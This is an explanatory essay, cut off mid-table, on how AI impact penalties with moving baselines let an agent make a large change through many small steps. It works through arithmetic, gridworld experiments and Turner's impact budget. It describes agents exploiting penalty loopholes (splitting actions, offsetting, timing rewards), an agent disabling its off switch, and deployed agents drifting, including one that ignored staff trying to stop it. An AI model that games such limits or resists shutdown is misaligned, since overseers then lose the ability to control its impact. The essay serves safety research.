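# Stopping an AI from achieving a large impact through many individually small steps

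## How small steps add up when the baseline moves

An impact penalty reduces an AI system's reward in proportion to how much its actions change the world, and is meant to make the AI do its task and little else. To measure change, the penalty compares the actual state of the world with a baseline. A large change remains visible against a fixed baseline, however slowly the AI brought it about. But if the baseline moves along with the AI, so that yesterday's changes count as normal today, the AI can make a large change through small steps without any single comparison revealing the total. Environmental regulators have dealt with the same problem since the 1970s, because they review roads, wells and pipelines one project at a time.

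The case for low impact begins with the fact that safe goals are hard to write down. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, consider requests such as "filter spam in this account" and "cure this person's cancer". A weak AI would carry them out more or less as intended, but a very powerful one could filter the spam by shutting down the internet, or destroy the cancer cells by killing the patient. A designer can add exceptions to the goal, but the list has to grow with the AI's power. Armstrong and Levinstein propose leaving the goal crude and restricting how much the AI may change everything else.

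Arbital's *Low impact*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, suggests that "have fewer side effects" may be a simple enough idea for an AI to learn from a manageable amount of training. Teaching it to avoid only the bad side effects might be harder, because that requires a list of what people care about, and anything missing from the list is unprotected. Researchers have since become less hopeful about keeping human values out of impact measures altogether. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Victoria Krakovna of DeepMind said it was probably impossible to build a useful impact measure that contains no information about human preferences. She still saw low impact as a minimal kind of alignment that could prevent catastrophes even where an AI does not do quite what people want.

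Developers now also ask for low impact in words. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), its published rules for how its models should behave, lists controlling side effects and staying within bounds among the ways to reduce the damage from errors. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says models should take the same care when they fill in the details of a task on their own. Such instructions leave open what side effects should be measured from and how many small ones make a large one, both of which a formula has to specify.

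### The penalty and its baseline

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the total that an AI receives at each step as

reward − β × d(actual state, baseline state).

Here d is the deviation measure, which turns the difference between two states into a number, and the weight β sets the penalty per unit of deviation. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans found that most proposals in the literature fit this form (*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, 2021).

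*Low impact versus low side effects* (Armstrong, 2017) describes a simple deviation measure that takes a weighted sum of the changes in a huge number of variables, such as stock prices, air pressure and the odds of films winning Oscars. The weights depend on what the penalty is for. If it is meant to contain a powerful AI, a one-degree rise in the temperature of Venus should count as a disaster, because only an immensely powerful AI could cause it. The same rise hardly matters if the penalty is meant only to prevent harm to people.

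A designer sets a fixed baseline once. It may be the world as it was when the AI started, or the world as it would have become had the AI never acted. The starting world is a poor baseline wherever things change by themselves, because the AI can lower its penalty by preventing changes that people or nature would have made (interference). Using the world without the AI avoids this problem but gives the AI an incentive to counteract its own earlier effects (offsetting). In Arbital's example, an AI cures cancer and then acts to keep the annual death statistics where they were. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, add that reversing an old change can do severe harm, since people may have made decisions that rely on it.

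A moving baseline removes the AI's incentive to undo its earlier changes by renewing the comparison at each step. The best-known version, the stepwise inaction baseline, is what would have happened had the AI skipped only its last action. The AI is therefore penalized for each change only once, when it makes it. However, as Lindner and colleagues note, the comparison leaves out everything the AI did before its last step. This allows drift, a large total change made up of steps that are each small relative to the moving baseline.

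### One hundred steps of one unit

Suppose an AI clears 1 hectare of forest in each of 100 steps, and no forest would be cleared if it did nothing. The final change is 100 hectares against a fixed baseline. Against a moving baseline each step is a change of 1 hectare, but a plain sum of the 100 step penalties is still 100. A moving baseline therefore hides the total only when combined with another flaw, and several natural design choices are enough to introduce one.

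| Rule (weight of 1) | 100 steps of 1 | One step of 100 | 50 steps up, 50 down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final distance from a fixed baseline | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Plain sum of step penalties | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Sum, with steps under 2 exempt | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Sum of squared steps | 100 | 10,000 | 100 |
| Sum, discounted at 0.99 per step | about 63 | 100 | about 63 |
| Limit of 2 on each step | never binds | forbids the step | never binds |

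The first row counts the distance once, at the end. With a fixed baseline, Krakovna and colleagues' formula penalizes the current distance at every step, so the penalties would be 1, then 2, and so on up to 100, for a total of 5,050. Each further step that the change persists would add another 100, and this continuing penalty creates the pressure to offset.

A small-step exemption, a rule that leaves changes below a set size out of the count, does the most damage. If steps under 2 carry no penalty, then 100 steps of 1 carry no penalty, and neither do a million. There are still decent reasons to want an exemption, because every action disturbs something. According to Arbital, even the twitch of a thumb eventually produces infinitesimal forces on atoms on the far side of the galaxy. A designer who wants the AI to do anything at all has to disregard such tiny effects.

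The total disappears only if the rule discards each small difference after calculating it. Coarse measurement alone does not have this effect. Armstrong and Levinstein propose treating two worlds as the same when they agree on a long list of roughly measured variables. If the measurement rounds the quantity itself down to an even number, half of the AI's steps register as 0 and the other half as 2, and the sum is still 100.

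Squaring the deviation penalizes large changes disproportionately. The single leap then gets a penalty of 10,000, and the gradual route gets 100. Splitting the change further, into 200 steps of half a unit, lowers the total to 50. In general, the total penalty for n equal steps is 10,000 divided by n, so an AI that can divide its work finely enough incurs almost no penalty.

Reinforcement learning, the method of training an AI by reward, normally uses discounting, which makes later rewards and penalties count for less. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, the hundred penalties sum to (1 − 0.99^100) / 0.01, or about 63. If the AI went on forever, its total penalty would never exceed 100, while the quantity would grow without end. The discounted sum therefore no longer measures how much has changed. If the rewards shrink by the same factor, the AI's choice at any given step is still the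 same as before.

A limit on each step is the simplest case. If an AI may move the quantity by at most 2 per step and moves it by 1 each time, it never reaches the limit, no matter how many steps it takes.

### A price and a limit

Even the plain sum, which counts every unit, may not stop the AI. Suppose each step brings the AI a reward of 1.5 and a penalty of 1, for a net gain of 0.5. After 100 steps it is 50 ahead, and the next step is as attractive as the first. The AI will keep taking steps as long as the reward for each one exceeds the penalty.

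Raising the weight does not help much. In the 100-step example, the AI goes on indefinitely at any weight below 1.5 and never takes the first step at any weight above 1.5. No weight produces anything in between, such as stopping at 40. Naiff and Goel make the general point that the AI does nothing if the weight is too high and may cause a large unintended impact if it is too low. The usual procedure is to start with a very high weight and lower it until the AI does something useful, but Lindner and colleagues warn that this can jump straight from inaction to unsafe behaviour.

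Lindner and colleagues point out a theoretical link between penalties and constraints: the penalty weight can be read as the value at which an AI facing a penalty would choose the same solution as an AI facing a constraint. In the example that weight is 1.5, which leaves the AI indifferent between taking no steps and taking a million, so the weight does not determine the total that the designer had in mind. For a penalty to stop the AI, either the returns must fall or the weight must rise as the total grows.

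With a fixed baseline, it is easy to design a penalty that grows by more with each step. Suppose the penalty is 0.01 times the square of the final distance from the baseline. The first step adds 0.01 to the penalty, the second adds 0.03, and the 76th adds 1.51, which is more than the step's reward of 1.5, so the AI stops after 75 steps. With a moving baseline, the same formula adds only 0.01 for each step, no matter how many the AI has already taken, so it keeps going.

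Armstrong and Levinstein get a similar effect by requiring an upper bound on the task reward, so that the AI cannot accept a huge penalty in exchange for a huge gain. If the task reward can never exceed 30 and each unit of impact subtracts 1, any plan with more than 30 units of impact is worse for the AI than doing nothing. This limit holds only if the penalty counts the whole impact, and only for the period the bound covers. If the AI receives a new task worth up to 30 every morning, the limit allows another 30 units of impact each day.

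The direct approach is an impact budget, which is an upper limit on the total impact of all steps so far. *Towards a New Impact Measure* (Turner, 2018) proposed limiting an AI to a budget of N small units of impact. A budget of 40 stops the AI in the example at a total impact of 40, however much reward its steps earn. Someone has to choose the budget, and the running total has to be stored and carried over from one task to the next.

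### Path length and net change

A sum of steps can also overstate the change. If the AI moves a quantity 50 steps up from 0 and then 50 steps down, the sum is 100 because it counts the whole path. Measuring from a fixed baseline gives the net change, which is 0.

People want an AI to undo some of its effects. Naiff and Goel argue for short-term offsetting with the example of a robot that opens the door to fetch groceries and should close it before it leaves. If impacts are simply summed, closing the door adds as much to the total as opening it did. An AI with an impact budget would have even more reason to leave the door open, since closing it would take up budget that the AI could use for its task.

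Griffin, Skalse and colleagues (2022), in *All's Well That Ends Well*, found a step-by-step penalty that avoids this. The penalty at each step is the distance from the baseline after the step, multiplied by the discount factor, minus the distance before it. Without discounting, a step away from the baseline adds 1 to the total and a step towards it subtracts 1, so the intermediate distances cancel. They proved that the total penalty depends only on the AI's final impact, so it is 100 for the outward march and 0 for the round trip.

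The total penalty still depends on discounting. As Naiff and Goel set out, it equals the final distance times the discount factor raised to the number of steps. With a discount factor of 0.99, the penalty for a change of 100 units is about 37 if the episode ends after 100 steps and less than 1 if it ends after 500. Reducing the penalty when the AI undoes a change also rewards it equally for closing the door and for reversing the benefits that its task was meant to bring. Moving baselines were supposed to remove the incentive to reverse those benefits. The choice between limiting path length and limiting net change probably depends on whether the designer is more worried about damage that the AI leaves unrepaired or about repairs that nobody asked for.

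### When splitting pays

The failures in the table have a common form. Write p(x) for the penalty on a change x. Splitting a change into parts never lowers the bill if, for any two changes x and y,

p(x + y) ≤ p(x) + p(y).

The penalty for a combined change must be at most the sum of the penalties for its parts. Ordinary distances satisfy this condition, known as the triangle inequality, because a detour is never shorter than the direct route. Arbital's sketch of an impact penalty assumes a distance between outcomes that follows the standard rules, so it satisfies the condition too. The exemption violates it, because the penalty is 100 for the whole change and zero for the parts. Squaring also violates it, because the penalty is 10,000 for the whole and only 100 for all the parts together. Discounting violates it in a slightly different way, because a part that the AI postpones gets a smaller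 penalty than the same part would today.

The condition is easy to meet. A penalty equal to the square root of the change meets it, but this penalty is 10 for a single change of 100 and totals 100 for a hundred changes of 1, so it encourages the AI to make changes all at once. The condition also doesn't limit the total impact, since the AI that earns 1.5 and loses 1 to the penalty has a penalty that meets it.

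A more serious problem is that harm often grows faster than the impact that causes it. If a river can absorb 90 units of pollution but dies at 100, then 100 units do far more harm together than the sum of what each would do alone. A penalty that reflected this would have to rise steeply with the total. Such a penalty works well when impact is measured against a fixed baseline, but when the baseline moves, an AI can avoid it by splitting a large impact into small steps. The designer can keep the steep penalty and prevent this only by keeping a record of earlier steps.

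### Reviewing projects one at a time

Environmental review puts a public authority in the designer's position. When a developer proposes a project, such as a road or a gas well, the authority screens it by size or expected effect. Small projects go ahead with a short assessment or none, and larger ones need a full study before the authority decides. The natural comparison is between the world with the project and the world without it, and both include all the earlier roads and wells. That is a moving baseline, and the screening threshold is a small-step exemption. If the threshold is 2, a hundred projects of size 1 will go ahead without a full study. A developer may arrange this on purpose by segmentation, which means dividing one undertaking into parts that the authority reviews separately. Unlike in the case of a single AI, it can also happen when a hundred developers who have never met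 each propose one project.

In 1978 the United States Council on Environmental Quality issued regulations telling federal agencies to consider cumulative effects, the combined effect of an action with other past, present and reasonably foreseeable actions. The Council's *Introduction to Cumulative Effects Analysis* (1997) states that the most devastating effects may come from "individually minor effects of multiple actions over time". It also reports that agencies prepared 45,000 short assessments and 450 full impact statements in a typical year. Of 89 short assessments from the first half of 1992, only 35 mentioned cumulative effects, and nearly half of those 35 gave no evidence for their conclusions. The sample is small and old, but it suggests that a legal duty to consider cumulative effects does not ensure that agencies do so.

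The handbook makes the point about rivers too. Effects may add up, partly cancel, or interact so that the result is worse than their sum. The handbook therefore advises agencies to start with the resource and how much more it can bear. For the AI in the example, that would mean asking how far the quantity already is from 0 before asking what one more unit would do.

There is some evidence of a related problem in AI agents already in use. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu et al., 2026) sorts 695 publicly documented incidents into 12 overlapping types of agent failure. It classifies 56 of them as "accumulated behavioral drift", in which, over repeated use, the agent's conduct moves away from its intended role or from what its user currently wants. In 43 of the 56, the user was involved in each of the agent's contributions, and in the other 13 the agent worked largely on its own.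 Such failures rarely show in a single exchange. In one case, customers of an office vending business persuaded the Claude agent running it to cut prices and give away goods over three weeks, until the business went broke. The counts cover only incidents that reached public databases, so they cannot show how common the failure is.

Behavioural drift is a change in the agent, but the drift in the 100-step example is a change in the world, which an agent can cause without changing its behaviour. Both happened in the vending business, where the agent became easier to sway and the losses grew. The taxonomy includes a closer match to the arithmetic among its cases of failed human intervention. An Australian telecommunications firm's incident-management bot kept sending out field technicians in error, even though staff tried to stop it. Each dispatch was a small mistake of the same kind, and together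 they cost the firm a substantial sum.

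## The stepwise penalty in gridworld experiments

A moving baseline allows drift. Researchers adopted one mainly because fixed baselines made agents misbehave in a handful of small experiments designed by Krakovna and colleagues. An agent penalized for changing the world from its starting state took a diner's food away. Another, penalized for departures from how the world would have been without it, saved a vase, collected the reward and then let the vase break. The stepwise inaction baseline performed best in these tests.

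### Three baselines

At each step t, the agent is in a state sₜ and picks an action. It can choose to do nothing, which has the same effect as being off for that step. The penalty compares sₜ with a baseline state s′ₜ. There are three candidates for this baseline. In the formulas, the number in brackets is the step from which the agent does nothing.

| Baseline | Formula | The world it describes |
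|---|---|---|
| Starting state | s′ₜ = s₀ | The world as it was when the agent began |
| Inaction | s′ₜ = sₜ⁽⁰⁾ | The world now, had the agent done nothing since the beginning |
| Stepwise inaction | s′ₜ = sₜ⁽ᵗ⁻¹⁾ | The world now, had the agent skipped only its last action |

The first two are fixed baselines, although the inaction world goes on changing by itself.

Armstrong and Levinstein had earlier proposed a stricter version of the inaction baseline, the world in which nobody ever switches the AI on. To give that world a definite probability, they imagine sending the start signal along a wire through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. The penalty measures the difference between the world the AI expects given that the signal arrives and the world it expects given that the signal is blocked. They describe each possible state of the world by a long list of roughly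 measured variables. In one version, the AI compares each state's probability in the two cases, and the penalty is the largest difference.

An idle AI is a slightly different baseline from an absent one because, as Lindner and colleagues note, an agent's mere presence can influence its surroundings. Armstrong and Levinstein would keep the AI in a sealed box to stop people outside from seeing whether it is on and reacting to that.

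### Measuring what the agent can no longer reach

The experiments also needed a deviation measure. Krakovna and colleagues start from reachability, which is how easily the agent can get from one state to another:

R(x; y) = the highest expected value of γᴺ that any policy achieves,

where N is the number of steps from x to y and γ is a discount factor of at most 1. If y is out of reach, R is 0. With γ equal to 1, only the possibility of getting there counts, and the time it takes doesn't matter.

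An obvious penalty is unreachability, 1 − R(sₜ; s′ₜ), which measures how hard it is to return to the baseline. It reaches its maximum of 1 as soon as the agent does anything irreversible. An agent that has broken one vase receives the same penalty as an agent that has broken a hundred, so after the first accident the penalty gives it no reason to avoid breaking more.

Relative reachability is the repair. It takes every state s in turn, asks how much harder s is to reach now than from the baseline, and averages the losses:

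d(sₜ; s′ₜ) = average over all s of max(R(s′ₜ; s) − R(sₜ; s), 0).

Krakovna and colleagues illustrate the penalty with a room that holds two vases, which the agent can break but not mend. The room has four possible states: both vases intact, only the first broken, only the second broken, and both broken. From the intact room the agent can reach all four. Once it has broken one vase, it can reach only two, so the penalty (with γ equal to 1) is 2/4. Once it has broken both, it can reach only one, and the penalty is 3/4.

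The same calculation is less reassuring for a room with a hundred vases. Each break halves the number of states within reach, so the penalty is 1/2 for the first vase, 1/4 for the second and about 0.001 for the tenth. The total for all hundred is just under 1, less than twice the penalty for one. Breaking them one at a time doesn't change this total, because the stepwise penalties add up to exactly the distance from the intact room. But later damage adds almost nothing to the penalty. Suppose the agent gains 0.02 for each vase it breaks and the penalty has a weight of 1. In a room with one vase, the agent leaves it alone. In a room with a hundred, it breaks them all, because it gains 2 in total and the penalty is less than 1. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving some states more weight than others, perhaps based on human feedback. That could increase the penalty for later vases, but someone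 would have to supply the weights.

A third measure, attainable utility, compares how well the agent could pursue a range of other goals. In these experiments, it performed much like relative reachability.

### Sushi, vase and box

The test environments are gridworlds, small boards on which the agent moves one square at a time.

The sushi environment is a restaurant with a conveyor belt. After each of the agent's actions, the belt moves one square to the right, carrying a dish towards a hungry person who will eat it. The agent gets 50 points for reaching a goal square. It can go left and then down, which leaves the dish alone, or step into the dish's square and knock it off the belt. Both routes take the same number of steps. Under the starting-state baseline, an eaten dish is a permanent departure from the starting world, so the agent has a reason to prevent the meal (interference). Under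 either inaction baseline, the person also eats the sushi in the comparison world, so the agent is not penalized for the meal.

In the vase environment, the belt carries a vase that will break at the end, and the agent gets 50 points for taking it off. Under the inaction baseline, the vase in the comparison world is broken because nobody rescued it. The agent takes the vase off the belt and collects its points, but from then on it receives a penalty at every step because the vase is whole. It then puts the vase back on the belt to end the penalties. This is offsetting, and here it undoes what the agent was supposed to achieve. The stepwise baseline removes the incentive. Once the vase is off the belt, skipping an action leaves it there, so the vase is intact in the comparison world too.

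The box environment tests the deviation measure. A box blocks the way to the goal, and the agent loses a point for each move. On the shortest route, the agent pushes the box down into a corner, where it can't be moved out again. On a slightly longer route, the agent pushes the box to the right. It could later push the box back, but would end up on the other side of it, so neither route allows a return to the exact starting state. Unreachability therefore gives both routes a penalty of 1, and the agent takes the shorter one. Relative reachability gives the corner a higher penalty, because the agent can no longer reach any state in which the box is elsewhere.

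### What the experiments found

Krakovna and colleagues trained agents by tabular Q-learning, a method in which the agent keeps a table of how good each action is in each state and updates it by trial and error. They combined each of the three baselines with each of eight versions of the deviation measures, giving 24 penalties. The versions differed in whether they discounted reachability by time and whether they counted gains as well as losses. Each agent trained for 10,000 episodes, with no random exploration in the last 1,000. The researchers averaged the results over 20 runs and scaled them so that the best possible behaviour scores 1 and the unsafe behaviour scores 0.

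| Measure and baseline | Sushi | Vase | Box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreachability, starting state | pass | pass | fail |
| Unreachability, inaction | pass | fails if discounted | fail |
| Unreachability, stepwise inaction | pass | pass | fail |
| Relative reachability, starting state | fail | pass | pass |
| Relative reachability, inaction | pass | fails in 3 of 4 versions | pass |
| Relative reachability, stepwise inaction | pass | pass | pass |

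An agent with no penalty scored 0.8 on sushi, 0.98 on the vase and 0 on the box. A badly chosen penalty was much worse than none on sushi and the vase. Relative reachability with the starting-state baseline scored 0 on sushi, and its discounted version with the inaction baseline scored 0 on the vase. Unreachability passed the sushi test only by accident, because the starting state is out of reach whatever the agent does there, so the penalty is always 1 and doesn't affect its choices.

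One version of relative reachability passed all three tests with the fixed inaction baseline. It ignored time and counted only losses, so the agent received no penalty for taking the vase off the belt, which is reversible, and had nothing to offset. But in a fourth environment, the same penalty led the agent to disable its off switch. The researchers did not test the stepwise baseline there because their method of calculating it did not suit that environment.

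These scores are a best case. For each penalty, the researchers tried eight weights from 0.1 to 300 and kept the one that did best on a performance measure that reflected what they really wanted and that the agent could not observe. A designer with such a measure would hardly need an impact penalty. The agents also had a perfect simulator for the outcomes of doing nothing. More important for drift, each environment contains only one dish, one vase or one box, so no agent could have made a large change through many small ones. The stepwise baseline's success therefore doesn't show whether it would prevent such a change.

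### Effects that arrive later

In its simplest form, the stepwise baseline misses any harm that takes more than one step to happen. Suppose an agent drops a vase from a tall building. One step later, the vase is still intact in the air. By the time it hits the ground, the agent has taken other actions, and skipping the latest one would not have saved the vase.

The usual remedy is the inaction rollout. After each action, the agent simulates two futures in which it does nothing more, one starting from the actual state and one from the baseline state. In the first, the vase falls and breaks, and in the second, it stays on its ledge. The penalty is based on the difference between these futures, so the agent is penalized as soon as it lets go of the vase.

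Krakovna and colleagues add up both futures in full, giving less weight to later steps. A permanent loss that begins k steps after the action counts for γᵏ of its full size, so the agent's penalty is very small if the harm arrives late enough. An earlier version compared the two futures at one chosen moment and missed anything that happened later.

Lindner and colleagues object to the assumption that the agent will take no further action, because an agent considering a jump then has to evaluate it as if it could not prepare for the landing. They would prefer rollouts that follow the agent's actual plan.

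### How a harm becomes the default

Rollouts leave a deeper problem, which the designers of the tests themselves found. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent that has to go to the store. If it opens the front door and leaves it open, the wind will knock over a vase inside. The agent is penalized when it opens the door, because the rollout includes the broken vase. Once the agent is outside, the vase will break if it does nothing, so the broken vase is now part of the baseline. The agent then gets no further penalty for leaving the door open, and closing it does not cancel the earlier penalty.

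Tuning the penalty does not help, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the trip to the store is worth 10 points and the predicted breakage carries a penalty of 4. The agent opens the door, takes the penalty and leaves with a net gain of 6. It has no reason to spend an extra step closing the door. If the designer raises the penalty above 10, the agent stays at home. No penalty size makes it go out and close the door behind it. With the fixed inaction baseline, where the vase stays whole, the agent is penalized only if the vase actually breaks, so it closes the door as long as that takes less than 4 points' worth of effort.

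Krakovna, writing as Vika (2020), gives a more alarming example in *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures*. An agent has to drive a car along a straight road from A to B, and a pedestrian is crossing at a red light on the way. Once the agent accelerates, the car keeps its speed unless the agent intervenes. The rollout at the start predicts the collision, so the agent receives the penalty for it then. By the time the car approaches the light, it will hit the pedestrian by default. Driving on adds no penalty, while braking departs from the baseline and would probably incur one. The fixed baseline, in which the car never left A, gives the agent a reason to stop.

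This failure differs from drift. The agent receives a penalty for the full harm, but while the harm is still avoidable, and nothing it does later changes that penalty. In both failures, the baseline includes the effects of the agent's own earlier actions.

Closing the door, stopping at the light and putting the vase back on the belt are all offsetting. Offsetting is harmful when it undoes an effect the task was meant to achieve, such as keeping the vase intact. It is useful when it undoes an effect that wasn't part of the task's purpose, such as the open door, which was only a means of getting to the store. The stepwise baseline removes the incentive for both kinds.

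Krakovna and colleagues' 2020 paper therefore recommends running the baseline from the start of the episode, which reverses the earlier preference for the stepwise version. The paper replaces the impact penalty with a reward for remaining able to do possible future tasks, counting only those that would have been possible if the agent had done nothing. When this reward was calculated exactly, the agents caused no interference or side effects in any environment where exact calculation was feasible. When a neural network approximated it, they caused an average of 0.53 side effects per episode in a puzzle with two boxes and 1.04 in one with three. But the vase in these tests stood still on the floor, so the experiments did not repeat the conveyor-belt test that the fixed baseline had failed. The case against the stepwise baseline rests on the door argument, which seems logically sound to me,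 but the main experiments did not test that either.

### Two repairs, and the return of drift

The first fix keeps the fixed inaction baseline but changes the task reward. The agent gets a point for every step at which the vase is safe, instead of a single reward for taking it off the belt. It then loses reward if it puts the vase back, but closing the door is still worthwhile. Vika argues that it is reasonable to require this of a reward, since designers are better at describing what an agent should do than at listing everything it should not.

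Lindner and colleagues raise three objections. A reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also make the agent ignore the side effects of staying in the finished state. Many tasks have no finished state and instead provide rewards bit by bit. And an agent rewarded for as long as the task stays done has a reason to avoid being shut down.

The second repair, for cases where such a reward is not feasible, resets the inaction baseline whenever the agent receives a reward. After the rescue, the baseline is a world in which the agent saved the vase and then did nothing, so the agent has no reason to put it back. Between rewards the baseline stays fixed, so the agent still has a reason to close doors. Vika assumes that rewards are rare, and adds rollouts at each reset to catch delayed effects.

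In the forest example, resetting the baseline removes the limit on total clearing. Suppose the AI clears 1 hectare per step and receives a reward of 15 after every tenth hectare. The penalty is applied at each reward and equals 0.01 times the square of the distance from the baseline. With a fixed baseline, the first ten hectares add 1 to the penalty, the next ten add 3, and the ninth ten add 17. Since 17 exceeds the reward, the AI stops at 80 hectares at the latest. If the baseline resets at each reward, no comparison covers more than 10 hectares. Every ten hectares then add 1 to the penalty and bring a reward of 15, so the AI never stops.

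So resetting the baseline at each reward brings drift back, and the interval between rewards determines how much change can pass in one comparison. The baseline is fixed if the only reward comes at the end, and practically stepwise if there is a reward at every step. Naiff and Goel describe the same compromise for an agent that plans a fixed number of steps ahead, which has an incentive to offset within that window and can miss delayed effects beyond it. Another weakness of resetting at each reward is that the agent may influence the timing, since an AI that can collect its reward in instalments can also decide when its earlier changes become part of the baseline.

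Even the never-switched-on baseline is fixed only for a single AI, so it resets when the next AI starts in a world that the previous one has already changed. Armstrong and Levinstein acknowledge that a series of low-impact AIs could have a large impact together. They suggest making each AI indifferent to the existence and outputs of the others, and call this a patch. Elsewhere they use similar indifference to get a large impact on purpose. Two AIs aim a laser at an asteroid, one supplying the horizontal coordinate and the other the vertical. Each assumes that the other is off and expects the laser to miss, so each counts its own impact as low, and together they deflect the asteroid. Indifference may keep AIs from conspiring, but it does not limit their combined impact.

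### Is doing nothing a safe standard?

All the inaction baselines treat doing nothing as harmless. This is reasonable for a cleaning robot, but Lindner and colleagues point out that an AI driving on a highway would probably crash if it did nothing. The problem is worst for the stepwise baseline, which compares each action with letting go of the wheel at that moment. Krakovna and colleagues had already noticed that on a winding road such an agent would receive no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the car would have crashed in the comparison world. A fixed baseline has the same problem if the AI takes over a car that is already moving. A designer could define a safer default, such as following the road, but would have to do so separately for each kind of task.

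The other objection concerns systems in which small differences grow. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine an AI that makes breakfast for a capricious voter on the day of a very close election. The voter gets apricots instead of biscuits, votes for Alice instead of Bob, and Alice wins. They do not want to count this as high impact, because many other small events could have swung the result. They therefore compare what the AI can predict in advance rather than what actually happens.

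Most later penalties compare one particular future with another. Lindner and colleagues argue that in a chaotic environment, almost any action then looks like a large change. If the designer lowers the penalty's weight enough for the agent to act, the penalty no longer separates real damage, such as a hurricane, from ordinary turbulence, such as a slight change in an afternoon's weather. Better prediction makes this worse because a more capable agent can trace more consequences of any action. Lindner and colleagues suggest returning to probabilities, averaged over all disturbances that do not come from the agent. In 2021 they knew of no one who had built such a penalty.

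### The stepwise baseline since 2025

The results from 2018 to 2021 come from agents that learned by filling in tables on tiny grids, and they don't indicate how often a current AI agent would interfere or offset. The analysis of incentives is less dated because it follows from the formulas, which researchers still use. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes penalties for departing from a baseline, often one in which the agent does nothing, as the typical approach to side effects.

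Tong, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination*, chose the stepwise version of the penalty because it does not penalize one action repeatedly or penalize doing nothing. Their gridworlds are based on a Chinese story in which a boy smashes a water vat to save a drowning child. In the simplest one, an empty vat stands in the agent's way. The agent left 3.8 percent of vats intact without the penalty and 99.5 percent with it. When there was a person in the vat, the agent with only the impact penalty rescued the person in 0.3 percent of episodes. Adding a reward for improving the other person's situation raised that to 99.8 percent. The boards have 35 squares and a few vats, so these experiments also provide little evidence about long series of small changes.

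In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) apply the same comparison to supervising more capable systems. Their method penalizes each action according to how much a group of overseers' ratings of it differ from their ratings of a cautious default in the same situation.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) describes an AI designed to let people correct it and shut it down. The design combines a round-by-round impact penalty with a "control meter" that accumulates across rounds. The penalty compares each round with a counterfactual in which the AI does nothing, so its baseline moves. The meter runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means that people have lost control entirely. Every action short of shutdown raises the meter by an amount the designer has assigned to that action, plus some random noise.

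The meter records gradual loss of control that a fresh comparison each round would miss, though it covers only that one kind of impact. Nayebi also proves that if the AI commits none of the safety failures the framework defines, the probability that the meter passes a given level λ within T rounds is at most exp(−λ²/2T). This limit approaches 1 as T grows. For a level of 0.9 and 100 rounds, it is about 99.6 percent, so the proof rules out very little over a long series of steps.

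## A running total of impact: the 2018 attainable utility proposal

Nayebi's meter adds up only the loss of human control, while Alex Turner's 2018 proposal adds up an AI's impact in general and limits the total. Turner's proposal is the most explicit attempt to bound what an AI can do through many small steps. He and several co-authors later tested its measure of impact, but without the limit.

### Ability as a measure of impact

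Turner defines impact as a change in the ability to achieve goals. An AI that makes one paperclip can still do almost anything else with its remaining energy and materials, but turning the planet into paperclips would use up what every other goal needs. Acquiring a lot of power also counts as impact, because it raises the ability to achieve most goals. In a 2021 interview on AXRP, Turner described starting with a partial goal such as "Make me widgets", which leaves out everything about not breaking things, and subtracting a penalty for how much the agent changes what it is able to achieve.

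The attainable utility of a goal is the best score the agent could expect on that goal over a set number of steps if it pursued nothing else from now on. Scores run from 0 to 1, and a switched-off agent scores 0 on every goal.

To calculate the penalty for an action, the agent predicts two futures. In one it takes the action and then does nothing until the end of its plan. In the other it does nothing from the start. The penalty is

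penalty(a) = sum over goals u of w(u) × |Qᵤ(act, then nothing) − Qᵤ(nothing)|,

where Qᵤ is the attainable utility of goal u at the end of the plan. The weights w(u) favour simpler goals and add up to at most 1, so the penalty is also between 0 and 1. In principle the sum covers every goal that a computer program could express, which is far too many to calculate, so any working version needs a short list. The full design also compares attainable utilities right after the action and uses the larger of the two penalties, in order to catch effects that fade before the plan ends.

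### One paperclip as the unit

A penalty of 0.003 means little by itself. Turner therefore imagines a device that makes one paperclip, using a tiny amount of energy, whenever the agent sends it a signal. The penalty for sending that signal is the impact unit. The designer allows the agent N such units, and the agent ranks its plans by a modified utility:

modified utility = u(plan) − [sum of the penalties for all actions in the plan] / (N × impact unit).

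The first term is the score on the task, again between 0 and 1. The second is the share of the budget that the plan uses. A plan that exceeds the budget scores below 0, so the agent never chooses it, because doing nothing never scores below 0. In the forest example, with one hectare as the unit and N = 40, clearing 41 hectares would subtract 1.025, which is more than the maximum task score. As in Armstrong and Levinstein's proposal, the limit comes from combining a penalty on impact with a cap on the task score. Each unit of impact subtracts 1/N, so an agent whose task is worth only 0.3 will stop well before it reaches the budget.

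Turner gives an example with N = 1 and an impact unit of 0.5. An agent can knock over a bucket of red paint, which is its task, or enter a closet through a one-way door. The penalty gives equal weight to four goals: a painted floor, an unpainted floor, being in the closet, and being outside it. Knocking over the bucket makes only the unpainted floor unattainable, so the penalty is 1/4, or half the budget, and the modified utility is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Entering the closet rules out two goals and adds no utility, for a score of −1, so the agent spills the paint and then stays where it is.

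We can use the same numbers to see why Turner expected such an agent to accept being switched off. Suppose a person is 95 percent likely to shut it down. If the agent disables the switch, every goal on its list goes from unattainable to attainable in those 95 percent of cases. The penalty is 0.95, or 1.9 times the budget, so no task would justify disabling the switch.

The agent could enlarge the unit by making paperclips more disruptive. To prevent this, Turner adds a penalty of 1.01, more than the agent can gain from any task, to any action the agent expects to have that effect. Turner also suggests using the smallest nonzero value of the unit that the agent has ever calculated, so a single estimate at a tenth of the usual value would permanently cut the budget to a tenth.

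### Cutting a plan into finer steps

An agent with a budget might try to lower its bill by splitting one large action into many small ones. Under Turner's rule this never works, and the proof is short. Take a plan to open a door, walk across the room and sit down. There are four possible futures, all running for the same three steps:

| Future | What the agent does | Attainable utility of some goal |
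|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing for three steps | Q₀ |
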